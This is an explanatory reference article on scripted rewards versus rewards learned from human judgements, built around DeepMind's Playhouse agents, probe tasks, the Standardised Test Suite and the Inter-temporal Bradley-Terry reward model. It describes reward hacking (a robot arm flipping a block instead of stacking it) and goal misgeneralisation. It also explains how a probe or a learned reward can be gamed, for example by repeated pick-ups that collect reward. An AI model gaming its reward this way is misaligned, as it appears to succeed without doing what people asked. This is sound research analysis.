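# Scripted rewards and rewards learned from human feedback: why agents trained on scripted tasks fail with people

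## Agents, rewards and human instructions: the basic ideas

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by scoring what it does. After the agent acts, it receives a number, called a reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make higher rewards more likely. In Go or StarCraft, code can compute the reward because the rules settle who won. Most of what people ask of each other has no rule that settles whether it was done. If a person tells a character in a simulated house to "set a cup down near me", the reward can come from a program that a researcher wrote beforehand, or from a second neural network trained on people's judgements of similar behaviour. The choice matters because agents that score well under the researcher's program can do badly when ordinary people give the instructions.

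*Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (DeepMind Interactive Agents Team, 2022) uses a cup request like this one to show why success is hard to score. People can word the request and fulfil it in many ways, the colour of the cup should make no difference, and "near" has no fixed meaning. If a programmer defined "near" as within half a metre, a cup at the speaker's elbow but 51 centimetres away would fail, and a cup on the floor behind the chair would pass. DeepMind's *Building interactive agents in video game worlds* (2022) gives a similar example. If someone asks for a ball "close to the box", putting it inside the box gets it as close as possible, but is probably not what the speaker wanted.

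### Agents, policies and rewards

An agent is a program that takes in observations and puts out actions. Its policy is a probability distribution over the next action, given everything observed so far. This is written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$, where $a_t$ is the action at time $t$, $o_{\le t}$ are the observations up to then, and $\theta$ are the adjustable weights of a neural network. An episode is one run from start to finish, and a trajectory is the record of what happened in it. A reward is a number that scores all or part of a trajectory. Reinforcement learning changes $\theta$ so that actions that led to more reward become more probable.

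Behavioural cloning (BC) uses no rewards. Researchers record a person doing something and train the network to predict, from the same observations, what the person did next. Training minimises $-\sum_t \ln \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t})$, which is small when the network gives high probability to the actions the person took. The sum does not depend on whether the person succeeded. DeepMind notes that imitation gives every moment of an interaction equal weight, including the many moments when little is at stake.

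In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, DeepMind's Interactive Agents Group (2020) considered training an agent from scratch using human judgements of its behaviour. If the agent succeeds by accident once in a thousand tries, a judge has to watch roughly a thousand tries to see one success. Until then, nearly all the feedback is the same, so the agent can learn little from it about which actions were better. The group therefore argued for cloning human behaviour first and adding human judgement once the agent succeeds often enough for the feedback to be useful.

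Rewards come in two kinds, scripted and learned. A hand-written program computes a scripted reward from the state of the environment (is the object off the floor?) or from the text of an answer (does it match the stored one?). Researchers often call the condition the program tests the "ground truth". The term refers only to that condition, such as two objects being within some distance of each other, and not to whether the person who asked would be satisfied. A learned reward comes from a reward model, a network trained on people's judgements to score behaviour. Training an agent to maximise a learned reward is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

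Language models are now also trained with a form of scripted reward. *Tulu 3* (2024) named this method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). A deterministic function checks the model's answer and gives a fixed reward if it passes and zero if it doesn't. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists areas where such checks are available, including mathematics, program code that has to pass unit tests, formal proofs and games. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats RLVR and RLHF as separate parts of the same training process, with RLHF the more established of the two.

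### What training fixes in advance

Both kinds of reward go into the same objective. Leaving out refinements such as discounting later rewards, it is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{c \sim D}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid c)}\big[\,R(c,\tau)\,\big]$$

The agent receives an instruction $c$ drawn from a distribution $D$ and acts on it, producing a trajectory $\tau$. The rule $R$ then scores the result. The objective $J$ is the average score over many such draws, and training adjusts the agent's weights to maximize this average.

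So before training starts, somebody has fixed two things: which instructions the agent will meet and how often ($D$), and what counts as carrying them out ($R$). These are separate choices, and it is possible to change one while holding the other still. Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward*, did this in a small grid world where an agent moves coloured blocks around. They kept the same 990 possible instructions and varied only the source of the reward. With a reward model that had learned from examples of finished arrangements, the agent succeeded 99.5% of the time. With the programmed reward, plus an extra training exercise in predicting rewards, it reached 99.9%. On a fixed and narrow set of instructions, then, it made almost no difference to the final score whether the reward was learned or scripted. (The instructions came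 from a small formal grammar and the examples were not people's ratings, so this shows that the two choices can come apart, and not much about human requests.)

In practice the two choices are usually linked. *ReSyn* (2026), which builds training tasks for language models automatically, describes an RLVR training set as a collection of pairs, each a question with its own verifier, so nobody can add a question without also supplying a way to check the answer. Bahdanau and colleagues state a stronger general requirement, that a programmed reward needs a full interpreter of the instruction language, able to compare any admissible instruction with any state of the world. As a result, $D$ ends up consisting of instructions whose rewards somebody was able to script. A reward model, by contrast, returns a number for any instruction, though that number may be wrong.

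An instruction that never occurs in $D$ contributes nothing to $J$, so two agents can have the same training score and behave quite differently on everything else. People care about a different average, which uses their own requests in place of $D$ and their own verdicts in place of $R$. In an invented example, an agent succeeds 95% of the time on six scripted tasks, one in ten requests from real people resembles those six, and the agent succeeds on 10% of the rest. Its success rate with people is 0.1 × 95% + 0.9 × 10%, or 18.5%, even if the program scored every training episode exactly as a person would have.

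If another person is in the room, the trajectory $\tau$ also depends on what that person does, although the formula doesn't show this explicitly. They might wait, move the cup themselves, or answer a question. An agent trained with a recording or a simulated partner has practised on a different distribution of trajectories than it would with a real person, regardless of the instruction or scoring rule.

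### The Playhouse

These differences show up in the Playhouse, a simulated house in a video-game engine that DeepMind's Interactive Agents Team introduced in *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* (2021). Its rooms, furniture and household objects change from episode to episode. Two players each steer a virtual robot that can walk about, grasp and move things, and type messages. The setter gives an instruction or asks a question, and the solver carries it out or answers. The agent plays the solver, working from a small image and the typed text, with no list of the objects in the house or their locations.

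Setters usually start from a loose prompt, such as "Ask the other player to hand you something", and make up the instruction after looking around. Sometimes they can choose any instruction they like. An episode lasts five minutes and includes about four instructions. The first recordings, in which people played both roles, contained 778,808 distinct instructions, which suggests that setters rarely repeat each other even when they work from the same short list of prompts.

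The team considered it infeasible to program reward functions for the whole Playhouse, because the possible interactions are too many and too unpredictable, and because whether a request has been met can be a matter of opinion. For example, in an episode that the Interactive Agents Group recorded in an earlier version of the environment, a setter looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to "lift the object next to the magenta table". The solver went to the table, found a blue keyboard there and lifted that. The researchers counted this as a success because the keyboard fit the description. A program with the aeroplane stored as its target would have given a reward of zero. To give full reward, the program would have had to accept any object near the table, which would have required someone to anticipate the ambiguity.

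### Why programs do most of the scoring

Reinforcement learning developed almost entirely with programmed rewards for practical reasons, and the Interactive Agents Team calls the approach "entirely sensible". Training requires an enormous number of scores. Even in a toy grid world with coloured blocks, the runs of Bahdanau and colleagues went past 100 million steps, or more than three million episodes of 30 steps each. At ten seconds per episode, a person would need over nine thousand hours to judge them all. A program can score them as fast as the simulator runs and costs almost nothing.

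Repeatability matters as much as cost. A deterministic check always gives the same behaviour the same score, so researchers can compare training methods knowing that the scoring hasn't changed. Human judgements aren't repeatable in this way, and Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe them as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. They also go out of date. The Interactive Agents Team points out that people can only judge behaviour they have seen, so someone has to collect more judgements when training leads the agent to behave in new ways. *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025), a survey, makes a similar case for language models, where reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) removes both the subjectivity of human preferences and the cost of collecting them. That is fair for arithmetic, but in the cup example, what counts as "near"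 still depends on what the person meant, even when no person does the scoring.

*Human Instruction-Following with Deep Reinforcement Learning via Transfer-Learning from Text* (2020) explains that agents learning from scratch need so many episodes that researchers usually have the simulator generate instructions from templates, which don't reflect the varied or ambiguous wording of real users. The program that computes a scripted reward also needs access to the state of the world, such as the position of every object. A simulator provides this information, but *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026), a survey of robotics, notes that open-ended real settings often don't. Scripted rewards therefore work best in simulated worlds with stock phrases, and researchers have mostly used them there.

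### Correct rewards and failed requests

An agent can complete every training task correctly, scored by a program that makes no mistakes on those tasks, and still fail the people it was built for. This happened in the Playhouse in 2022, when agents trained with scripted rewards did well on their six tasks but poorly on requests taken from human interactions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* overlooks this kind of failure. It says RLVR fails only when the model finds incorrect answers that pass the check. That may be true for the questions in the training set, but it leaves out requests for which nobody wrote a check.

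Two better-known failures are easily confused with this one. The first is reward hacking, also called specification gaming, where the agent gets a high score without producing the result the designer wanted. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) describes a simulated robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Part of its reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the agent flipped the block over instead of stacking it. (According to a comment on the LessWrong copy, this part was a fixed bonus for holding the block with that face above 3 centimetres.) Here the scoring rule is wrong on the training task itself, and anyone who watches the agent in training can see the problem.

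Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the scoring rule is correct. The agent learns a different goal that earned the same reward in training, and competently pursues it in a new situation where the two goals no longer coincide. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on a video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran skilfully to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. This changed the situations over which training averages the reward, but left the reward $R$ itself unchanged.

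*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) traces the first failure to an incorrect specification and the second to an underspecified one, where several goals fit the training data equally well. The scripted agents' trouble with people looks more like the second, but calling it goal misgeneralization may be an overstatement. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) reserve the term for agents that keep their abilities but use them to pursue the wrong goal. When they turned one agent's view of its world upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map, and they classed that as a failure of capability. An agent that has learned to lift things on command could fail a request to hand over a pear in either way. It might pick up the pear and keep holding it, as though every request were a request to lift something, or it might fail to understand the sentence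 and wander off. The person asking marks both as failures, so a success rate can't distinguish them.

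## What a scripted reward checks and how closely it follows human judgement

The scripted rewards in the Playhouse come from six small programs that DeepMind first wrote as tests, called scripted probe tasks. In each one, code fills in a template such as "Lift an X" with the name of an object. More code then reads the positions of objects, or the text the agent typed, and returns one or zero. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives the rules:

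| Task | Instruction | The program returns 1 if |
|---|---|---|
| Go | "Go near the X" | the agent gets within 1 m of the target in 30 seconds |
| Lift | "Lift an X" | the agent raises an X above 1 m within 2 minutes, without picking up anything else first |
| Position | "Put an X near a Y" | any X is within 1 m of any Y at any moment in the 2 minutes |
| Colour | "What colour is the X" | the agent's first answer is on a list of allowed colours |
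| Exist | "Is there an X in the room" | the agent's first answer is the correct "yes" or "no" |
| Count | "How many X are there in the room" | the agent's first answer is the correct number, from zero to five |

The objects and the agent's starting position change in each episode, and the researchers usually ran 1,000 episodes of a task to estimate an agent's success rate. Two years later, *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* tested its agents on the same six tasks, with slightly different wording.

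### Choices inside the tests

A programmer had to choose every number in that table. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (2022), DeepMind's study of how to measure agents like these, notes that a lift test needs an exact height and a rule for how that height changes with the object. One metre may suit a toy duck, but *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* gives the example of a table, which most people would call lifted once all four legs had left the floor.

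The Lift episode ends with a reward of zero as soon as the agent picks up the wrong object, so an agent that moves a ball out of the way to reach the duck fails. The Position rule applies throughout the episode, not just at the end, so an agent that carries a ball past the bed on its way to the door counts as having put the ball near the bed.

The question tasks need a list of right answers, and people have many ways to name a colour. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents* lists "light blue", "cyan" and "sky blue" as valid replies that a programmer may not have thought of, so a low Colour score doesn't prove that the agent can't tell colours apart. When the team later corrected its scoring of Count, the result for the same agent behaviour changed by up to 30%. The team warned that training on a reward with flaws like these would make agents less robust and less natural.

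The rule that the first answer decides the episode also penalises an agent for asking a question. If there are two balls in the room and the agent replies "Which one?", it gets zero. In the later project on learned rewards, DeepMind told its human raters to mark such questions as positive. Its instructions gave the example of a solver who is told to put the ball in the box and asks whether the setter means the white or the red one.

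People don't always pass these programs' checks either. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, people attempted the six tasks without any feedback on their success, and the programs passed 93% of their attempts at Lift but only 65% at Position. The researchers attribute this to people's sense of when they had finished, which didn't always match the programmed definition. Clumsiness with the controls probably caused some of the failures too, but we can't tell from the scores which failures had which cause.

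The programs can also score agents too highly. One agent in that study had no vision, yet it scored 56% on Exist, where about half the correct answers are "yes", and 28% on Count, where zero, one and two are the most common answers. The study's best agent, which could see, also scored 28% on Count, so that score alone doesn't show whether an agent can count.

### Requests with no test

In a blog post about the evaluation study, Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues (2022) contrast "Who won this game of Go?", which code can answer by counting stones, with "What are you looking at?". They did not know how to write code to answer the second question, because the right answer can depend on who is speaking, the size and shape of nearby objects, and whether the speaker is joking.

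The simulator has a record of every object in the agent's view and which one is in the middle, but that record doesn't determine which answers a person would accept. If the agent is facing a bookshelf with a blue vase on it, "the vase", "a bookshelf" and "your books" could all be good answers, while "the third shelf bracket" might be true and still strike the setter as a failure. To script the reward, a programmer would have to list the good answers for every view in every house. A neural network could judge the replies instead, but the reward would then no longer be scripted.

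DeepMind's setters asked this question regularly. The list of 25 prompts in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents* includes asking the other player to say what they are looking at or noticing right now. Six of the 25 correspond to the six probe tasks. A programmer could write tests for some of the others, such as putting three objects in a row, but would have to decide how straight the row must be. For others, such as asking the other player to "perform an activity of your choice", a programmer couldn't write a test until the setter had typed the instruction.

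### A distance test for "near me"

One of the human requests that DeepMind later used for testing was "What is color of chest which is near me". Even to find the right chest, a program needs a definition of "near me". Take a simpler invented request, "Put the duck near me", and borrow the one-metre limit from the probe tasks. If $x_T$ is the position of the duck when the solver has finished and $s_T$ is the position of the setter, the test is

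$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } \lVert x_T - s_T \rVert \le 1\text{ m} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose the setter is standing with her back to a wall, and the solver leaves the duck against the other side of it, in the next room. The duck is 40 centimetres from her, so the program gives full reward. But she can't see or reach the duck, so she marks the attempt as a failure.

Now suppose she is standing at a wide dining table. The solver puts the duck on the closest clear spot, 1.2 metres from her, and she leans over and takes it. She marks the attempt as a success, but the program returns zero.

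The programmer can fix both errors by requiring the duck to be in the same room and raising the limit to 1.3 metres, but each repair handles only the cases the programmer thought of. A duck on the floor behind the sofa, 1.25 metres away, would now wrongly pass. The limit should probably also depend on the object, since a wardrobe can be near someone at a distance where a teacup wouldn't be.

No distance limit for "near" could satisfy everybody, because people disagree about what the word means. *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* gives "near" as an example of a criterion on which raters can differ. When several raters marked the same episode of a human solver, 87.56% of the individual marks agreed with the majority, so a program that always matched the majority would still contradict about one mark in eight. These figures cover all kinds of requests and include careless mistakes, so they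 don't measure disagreement about "near" specifically.

### Splitting the gap

When a high score from the program turns into a low success rate with people, the cause may be the scoring rule or the change of instructions and partners. An accounting identity, original to this reference, separates the two. Let $R$ be the program's score for an episode and $H$ a person's verdict, each one or zero. Let $\mathbb{E}_S$ be the average over scripted instructions and $\mathbb{E}_N$ the average over natural ones, given by people who are present. For any one agent,

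$$\mathbb{E}_N[H] = \mathbb{E}_S[R] - \big(\mathbb{E}_S[R] - \mathbb{E}_S[H]\big) - \big(\mathbb{E}_S[H] - \mathbb{E}_N[H]\big)$$

This always holds because the added terms cancel. The first bracket is criterion mismatch, the difference between the program's score and a person's score for the same behaviour and request. The second bracket is the loss from changing the instructions and the partner, with people judging both cases.

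In an invented example, the program passes an agent in 90% of scripted episodes. People who watch the same episodes pass it in 84%, and people who give the agent their own requests pass it in 40%. The gap between the program and people judging the same episodes is 6 points, and the gap between scripted episodes and people's own requests is 44. A second agent has the same 90% and 40%, but people pass it in only 50% of its scripted episodes, so its gaps are 40 and 10 points. Better success tests would help the second agent a lot and the first very little, because the first mostly needs practice with other instructions or other partners.

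The first bracket can be small even when the program is often wrong. It equals the share of episodes that the program wrongly passes minus the share that it wrongly fails:

$$\mathbb{E}_S[R] - \mathbb{E}_S[H] = P(R=1,\,H=0) - P(R=0,\,H=1)$$

If the program wrongly passes ten episodes in a hundred and wrongly fails ten others, the bracket is zero, though a fifth of the rewards are wrong. These errors may not matter much for comparing agents, but they matter more in training, where an agent can learn to produce the behaviour that the program wrongly passes, and the bracket then grows.

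DeepMind's 2020 results give rough values for both ends of the identity, although the setters in that evaluation were recordings of people rather than people who were present. Averaged over the six probe tasks, the agent without vision scored about 20%, the best agent 57% and people 80%. When human raters judged the same three kinds of solver on requests that people had made up, the agent without vision succeeded 2% of the time, the best agent 57% and people more than 90%. Compared with these human-judged success rates, the probe average was 17 points too high for the agent without vision, equal for the best agent and at least 10 points too low for people. The equality for the best agent could reflect real agreement or two errors that cancel. The missing quantity is $\mathbb{E}_S[H]$, and measuring it requires people to watch and mark the probe episodes.

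### The Standardised Test Suite

Live evaluation, in which a person plays the setter and judges the agent, measures $\mathbb{E}_N[H]$ directly. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* calls it a "gold standard", but it is slow. The team used about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or more than 180 hours of play. It is also hard to control because setters tend to give somewhat easier instructions to less competent agents, so live scores understate the difference between agents.

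The team's alternative was the Standardised Test Suite (STS), which has agents take over partway through recorded human interactions. To build it, the team took a month of recordings of people playing together that no agent had trained on. It defined 16 categories of request, close to the prompts that setters receive, and picked ten scenarios for each, some easy and some hard. The test then runs as follows:

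1. The simulator recreates the house and replays the recording. During this context period the agent receives the human solver's observations and has to repeat the human solver's actions.
2. At a takeover point, for example when the setter has just typed "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow", the agent starts acting on its own and continues for a fixed time.
3. The agent does this ten times for every scenario, because it picks its actions partly at random and may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. With 160 scenarios, that makes 1,600 continuations per agent.
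4. People watch the videos, skipping back and forth as they like, and place one marker at the first moment of success or failure.
5. The agent's score is the percentage of continuations that people marked as successes.

In one failed attempt at the candle request, the agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a cushion with it. It apparently understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not the whole sentence. This attempt scores zero, the same as standing still, but researchers can watch the video to see what went wrong. The whole procedure takes less than a sixth as many human hours as live evaluation.

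### How well each measure ranks agents

The team then compared live evaluation with three measures that take fewer resources: the STS, the scripted probe tasks, and log probability, which is how much probability an agent gives to people's actions in recordings it hasn't trained on. For each measure they calculated a Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the measure ranks the agents in the same order as live evaluation and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. The correlation was 0.46 for log probability, 0.64 for the probe tasks and 0.81 for the STS.

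Log probability did worst partly because, like behavioural cloning, it gives every moment equal weight. The paper's example is a T-shaped maze, where only the turn at the junction matters, and that turn is a tiny fraction of all the steps. *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents* had already found that agents whose training stopped when they best predicted unseen recordings did worse with people than agents trained for longer.

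The differences between the three correlations are uncertain. The p-values published with the two lower figures, 0.045 and 0.003, imply that the comparison used about 19 agents. For a sample of that size, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.26 to 0.85 for the probe tasks and 0.56 to 0.92 for the STS. The order of the correlations is plausible, and it resembles what the paper reports from image captioning, where text metrics such as BLEU follow human judgement better than the training loss does. But about 19 agents, most of them variants of one design, can't establish how big the STS's advantage is.

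The STS differs from the probe tasks in two ways, since it uses people's own requests and their verdicts. Either difference could explain the rise from 0.64 to 0.81, so the rise doesn't show which bracket of the identity is larger. Some of the agreement is also by design, because the scenario categories follow the prompts used in live evaluation. The paper adds that researchers can filter scenarios to raise the correlation. A suite filtered this way would still need checking against agents that weren't used in the filtering.

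### Competent agents and gamed probes

DeepMind came to trust its probe tasks less as its agents improved. In 2020, *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* said that probe scores tended to correlate well with human evaluation. In 2021, *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents* said they didn't necessarily rise and fall with human judgement. In 2022, *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* described them as useful for spotting a particularly bad agent, but too noisy to trust once agents pass a certain level of competence.

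These statements are compatible. In 2020 the agents were very far apart. Human raters passed the four that had both vision and language 57%, 47%, 37% and 20% of the time, and the average probe scores put them in the same order. An agent that can't find an object or pick it up will fail at the probe tasks and at nearly everything people ask for, so almost any test of basic skills will identify it. Once all the agents can do those things, what separates them with people is more likely to be something the probes don't measure, such as following a long description or answering an unusual question. The remaining differences in probe scores then come from chance, or from skill at six particular tasks. (This explanation fits the results, but the paper reports only that the signal becomes unreliable.)

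A probe can also lose its value when someone optimises for it. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* describes a hypothetical task about moving objects whose scores follow human judgement closely. Somebody could design an agent that scores very well on this task but can't use language, which would make it nearly useless to a person. The correlation held among agents that had learned by imitating people, because their skills with objects and with words tended to improve together. It needn't hold for an agent built differently.

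Using the probe as a reward makes this a practical problem, because training then favours whatever raises the score. The paper describes its agents as variants of one that learned by behavioural cloning, and *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents* says that agents never received the probe scores as rewards. The 0.64 correlation among such agents therefore doesn't predict what will happen to an agent trained on the probes. That has to be tested separately, as DeepMind did later in 2022.

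### Errors and omissions in the STS

The STS depends on raters, who make mistakes. On a set of reference episodes with known answers, their balanced accuracy was close to 90%. (Balanced accuracy is the average of two figures: the share of real successes they marked correctly and the share of real failures.) If raters are wrong 10% of the time in both directions, an agent that really succeeds in a fraction $p$ of its continuations gets a measured score of

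$$0.9p + 0.1(1-p) = 0.1 + 0.8p$$

An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that succeeds 20% of the time scores 26%. The order stays the same, but the difference shrinks by a fifth. More continuations reduce the random variation in the scores but not this shrinkage.

Human solvers averaged only about 73% on the suite, although experts scored close to 100%. To find out why, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures. In 59, the player was at fault. The most common problem, with 25 cases, was that the player hadn't attempted the task at all, and others ran out of time or were careless. The other 41 were due to the rating. Raters had marked 11 successes as failures by mistake. Another 15 cases were ambiguous, often because people disagreed about shades of pink or off-white. In the remaining 15 the rater had been strict, for instance by rejecting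 a row of potted plants because some were lying on their sides. The researchers thought the row was good enough, so whether a strict verdict is an error depends on whose standard is used, and $H$ varies with the person who gives it.

Lucky guesses count as successes in the STS as well. The agent without vision did reasonably well on the suite's questions, many of which have a yes or no answer, but failed almost completely at instructions. The team left a correction for guessing to future work.

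The team also could not check the suite against live evaluation for its strongest agent, which was too large to run in real time. The correlation of 0.81 therefore comes from weaker agents, and the probe tasks had already shown that a measure can work for weak agents but become unreliable for better ones. The suite also needed harder scenarios once agents approached the average human score. For its later work on learned rewards, DeepMind collected 162 new scenarios from episodes in which setters had tried to challenge the agent.

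The largest omission is that the setter stops moving and typing at the takeover point. The original recording shows what the setter did next, but the setter was responding to the human solver, and those actions would rarely make sense as a response to the agent. So the suite can't test whether an agent can hand something to the setter, and an agent that asks "Which candle?" gets no answer. The team suggested cutting a conversation into separate one-turn scenarios, but doubted this would be realistic, since an agent's own earlier replies would have led the conversation somewhere else. It also suggested having a trained agent play the setter.

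## How a reward is learned from human judgements

The Standardised Test Suite is too slow for training because every attempt an agent makes takes up a person's time. A reward model learns to predict people's judgements from a limited number of examples. Researchers usually turn those judgements into numbers using a model of choice that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

### The Bradley-Terry model

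Suppose a person watches two attempts at a task, A and B, and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model gives each attempt a number called its utility, $U$, and the probability of picking A depends only on the difference between the two utilities:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\big(U(A) - U(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in utility into a probability. Equal utilities give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Adding ten points to every utility changes none of these figures, so people's choices can reveal differences in utility but not its absolute level.

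In training, the researchers know which attempts people chose and need to estimate the utilities. A network takes a record of an attempt and outputs an estimate of its utility, and training minimises $-\ln \sigma(U_{\text{preferred}} - U_{\text{rejected}})$. This loss is 0.13 if the network scores the preferred attempt 2 points higher than the rejected one, and 2.13 if it scores it 2 points lower. Minimising the loss moves the two utilities towards the order the person chose.

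*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out what the Bradley-Terry model assumes about people. Each answer has one true utility, each annotator adds a personal bias to it, and the annotator picks the answer with the higher total. The model follows if the differences between these biases have a logistic distribution. Under these assumptions, disagreement is random variation around a shared standard. This is reasonable for raters who sometimes make mistakes, but not for two groups who mean different things by "near".

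Reward models have little data on each answer. A public ranking of chatbots used 1.7 million comparisons to score 130 models, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward modelling, an answer typically appears in only one. One comparison is not enough to estimate an answer's utility, so the network has to estimate it from features the answer shares with others.

### Comparing whole episodes

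A language model can answer the same prompt twice, so it is easy to get two attempts that a person can compare. Two Playhouse episodes, however, have different houses, conversations and requests. The solver might fetch a duck promptly and then miscount the chairs in one episode, and build half a tower out of white objects in the other. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls this an "apples vs. oranges" comparison. A rater who did choose between them might pick the episode with the easier requests, which would teach the network little about the solver.

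The team considered having the agent try twice from the same starting conditions. This is difficult with a physical robot, since somebody has to put everything back. It also fails in long interactions, because two conversations that begin identically can be about different things a minute later.

Sun and colleagues, however, argue on theoretical grounds that comparing answers to different prompts should make the labels more accurate, and they find nothing in the Bradley-Terry model that rules out such comparisons. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in utility, and people judge large differences more reliably. In their worked example, quadrupling the variance of the utilities raises the share of pairs that annotators label correctly from 67.5% to 77.8%.

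The proof assumes that an annotator's accuracy depends only on the size of the difference in utility. DeepMind objects that it also depends on how alike the two things being compared are. If that is right, mixing episodes makes the differences larger but also makes judging harder, so accuracy could rise or fall overall. DeepMind reports this difficulty from experience and did not measure it, so the disagreement is partly over whether a five-minute interaction is like a text answer.

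### Marking progress within an episode

DeepMind avoided the problem by comparing different moments of the same episode, a method it named the Inter-temporal Bradley-Terry (IBT) model. Raters watched a recording from the solver's point of view, moving back and forth through it, and clicked on moments where the solver had made progress towards the current goal or moved away from it.

The instructions gave raters the example request "put the orange duck on the shelf in the bedroom". Raters were to place a positive mark when the solver picked up the duck, entered the bedroom or put the duck on the shelf, and a negative mark when it picked up something else, wandered into another room, knocked things over or typed something irrelevant. For questions, they marked each of the solver's replies as good or bad.

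A positive mark counts as a preference for the episode as it stands after the mark over how it stood before. Both moments have the same house and setter, so anything these add to the utility cancels out. The rater also doesn't need a numerical scale. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) groups this method with reward sketching, in which a person watches a recording and draws a curve of the reward over time. A sketch carries more information than a few clicks, but the person has to decide how high to draw the curve.

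The team collected 5,104,000 marks over 364,690 episodes, which is 14 marks per episode, or one every 21 seconds. At five minutes each, the episodes amount to about 30,000 hours of video. They came from three kinds of interaction:

- In episodes with a human setter and a human solver, most of the behaviour was good.
- In episodes with a human setter and an agent as solver, raters saw the behaviour that the team wanted to improve.
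- In "shared autonomy" episodes, a second person watched the agent, took over its body when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed back control. These recordings show mistakes followed by their corrections.

Most episodes had only one rater, and the average was 1.2, so the reward model rarely learns from several people's opinions of the same episode.

### The training loss

At each time $t$, the network reads all the images and text up to then and puts out a utility, $U_t$. Training goes through every pair of times in an episode, $t_1$ earlier and $t_2$ later, and the loss depends on which marks lie between them:

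| Marks between $t_1$ and $t_2$ | Loss | Effect of training |
|---|---|---|
| Only positive | $-\ln \sigma(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})$ | Raises the later utility above the earlier one |
| Only negative | $-\ln \sigma(U_{t_1} - U_{t_2})$ | Lowers the later utility below the earlier one |
| None | $C\,(U_{t_2} - U_{t_1})^2$ | Keeps the two utilities close together |
| Both kinds | No loss | None |

The constant $C$ sets the weight of the unmarked pairs. Without their penalty, the utility could change arbitrarily between marks, and the agent would receive rewards for moments that no rater had marked.

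The table follows Algorithm 1 in the paper's appendix, which avoids two problems with the equation in the main text. That equation has no minus sign and, after a positive mark, subtracts the later utility from the earlier one. It is easy to mistake for a log-likelihood to maximise, and maximising it would train the utility to fall whenever a rater saw progress. Minimising it moves the utilities in the right direction, but the gradient grows as the gap widens, so the utilities can keep growing apart without limit.

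Raters only click "better" or "worse", but the learned utilities rise and fall by different amounts, depending on how many raters mark an event and how much they agree. In a simplified case with one pair of neighbouring moments, many raters see nearly the same event. If 80% of their marks are positive and 20% negative, the loss is smallest when the utility rises by $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. If instead 90% of raters mark the event as positive and the others leave it unmarked, the best rise is about 1.1 with $C = 1$. If only 30% mark it as positive and the others leave it unmarked, the best rise is about 0.1.

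The size of a reward mostly reflects how consistently people mark an event, which may differ from how much the event matters. Nearly everyone will mark picking up the duck, so that step may earn as much as putting the duck on the shelf. The team acknowledges that its method treats every mark as equally important.

### A five-step example

The reward for each step is the change in utility, $r_t = U_{t+1} - U_t$. In this invented episode, the setter has asked for the orange duck to go on the shelf, and the utility starts at zero.

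| Step | What the solver does | Rater's mark | Utility afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Looks around the room | None | 0.1 | +0.1 |
| 2 | Picks up a blue ball | Negative | −1.2 | −1.3 |
| 3 | Puts the ball down | None | −1.1 | +0.1 |
| 4 | Picks up the orange duck | Positive | 0.3 | +1.4 |
| 5 | Puts the duck on the shelf | Positive | 2.0 | +1.7 |

The rewards add up to 2.0, the final utility minus the initial one. For step 2, the loss is $-\ln\sigma(0.1 + 1.2) = 0.24$. If the network had raised the utility by 1.3 in response to the ball, the loss would have been 1.54. The Lift probe program ends the episode with a reward of zero after a wrong pick, but with the learned reward the solver loses 1.3 and can still gain 3.1 by finding the duck.

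The six moments in this episode (its start and the end of each of its five steps) form 15 pairs. Five pairs have only positive marks between them, four have only negative marks, and two have none. The remaining four, including the pair formed by the episode's start and end, have both kinds, so they add nothing to the loss. This episode's loss therefore doesn't establish that a finished task with one mistake is better than no attempt at all. The final utility is higher than the starting utility because the two gains happen to exceed the one drop, and the network has to learn the sizes of these changes from many episodes.

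When the reward is the change in utility, what an agent gains by repeating itself also depends on how raters mark setbacks. If they mark every drop as a regression, an agent that repeatedly picks up and drops the duck gains and loses about the same amount each time. If they tend to leave drops unmarked, the utility stays up after each drop and rises again with the next pick-up, so the agent can collect reward without going near the shelf.

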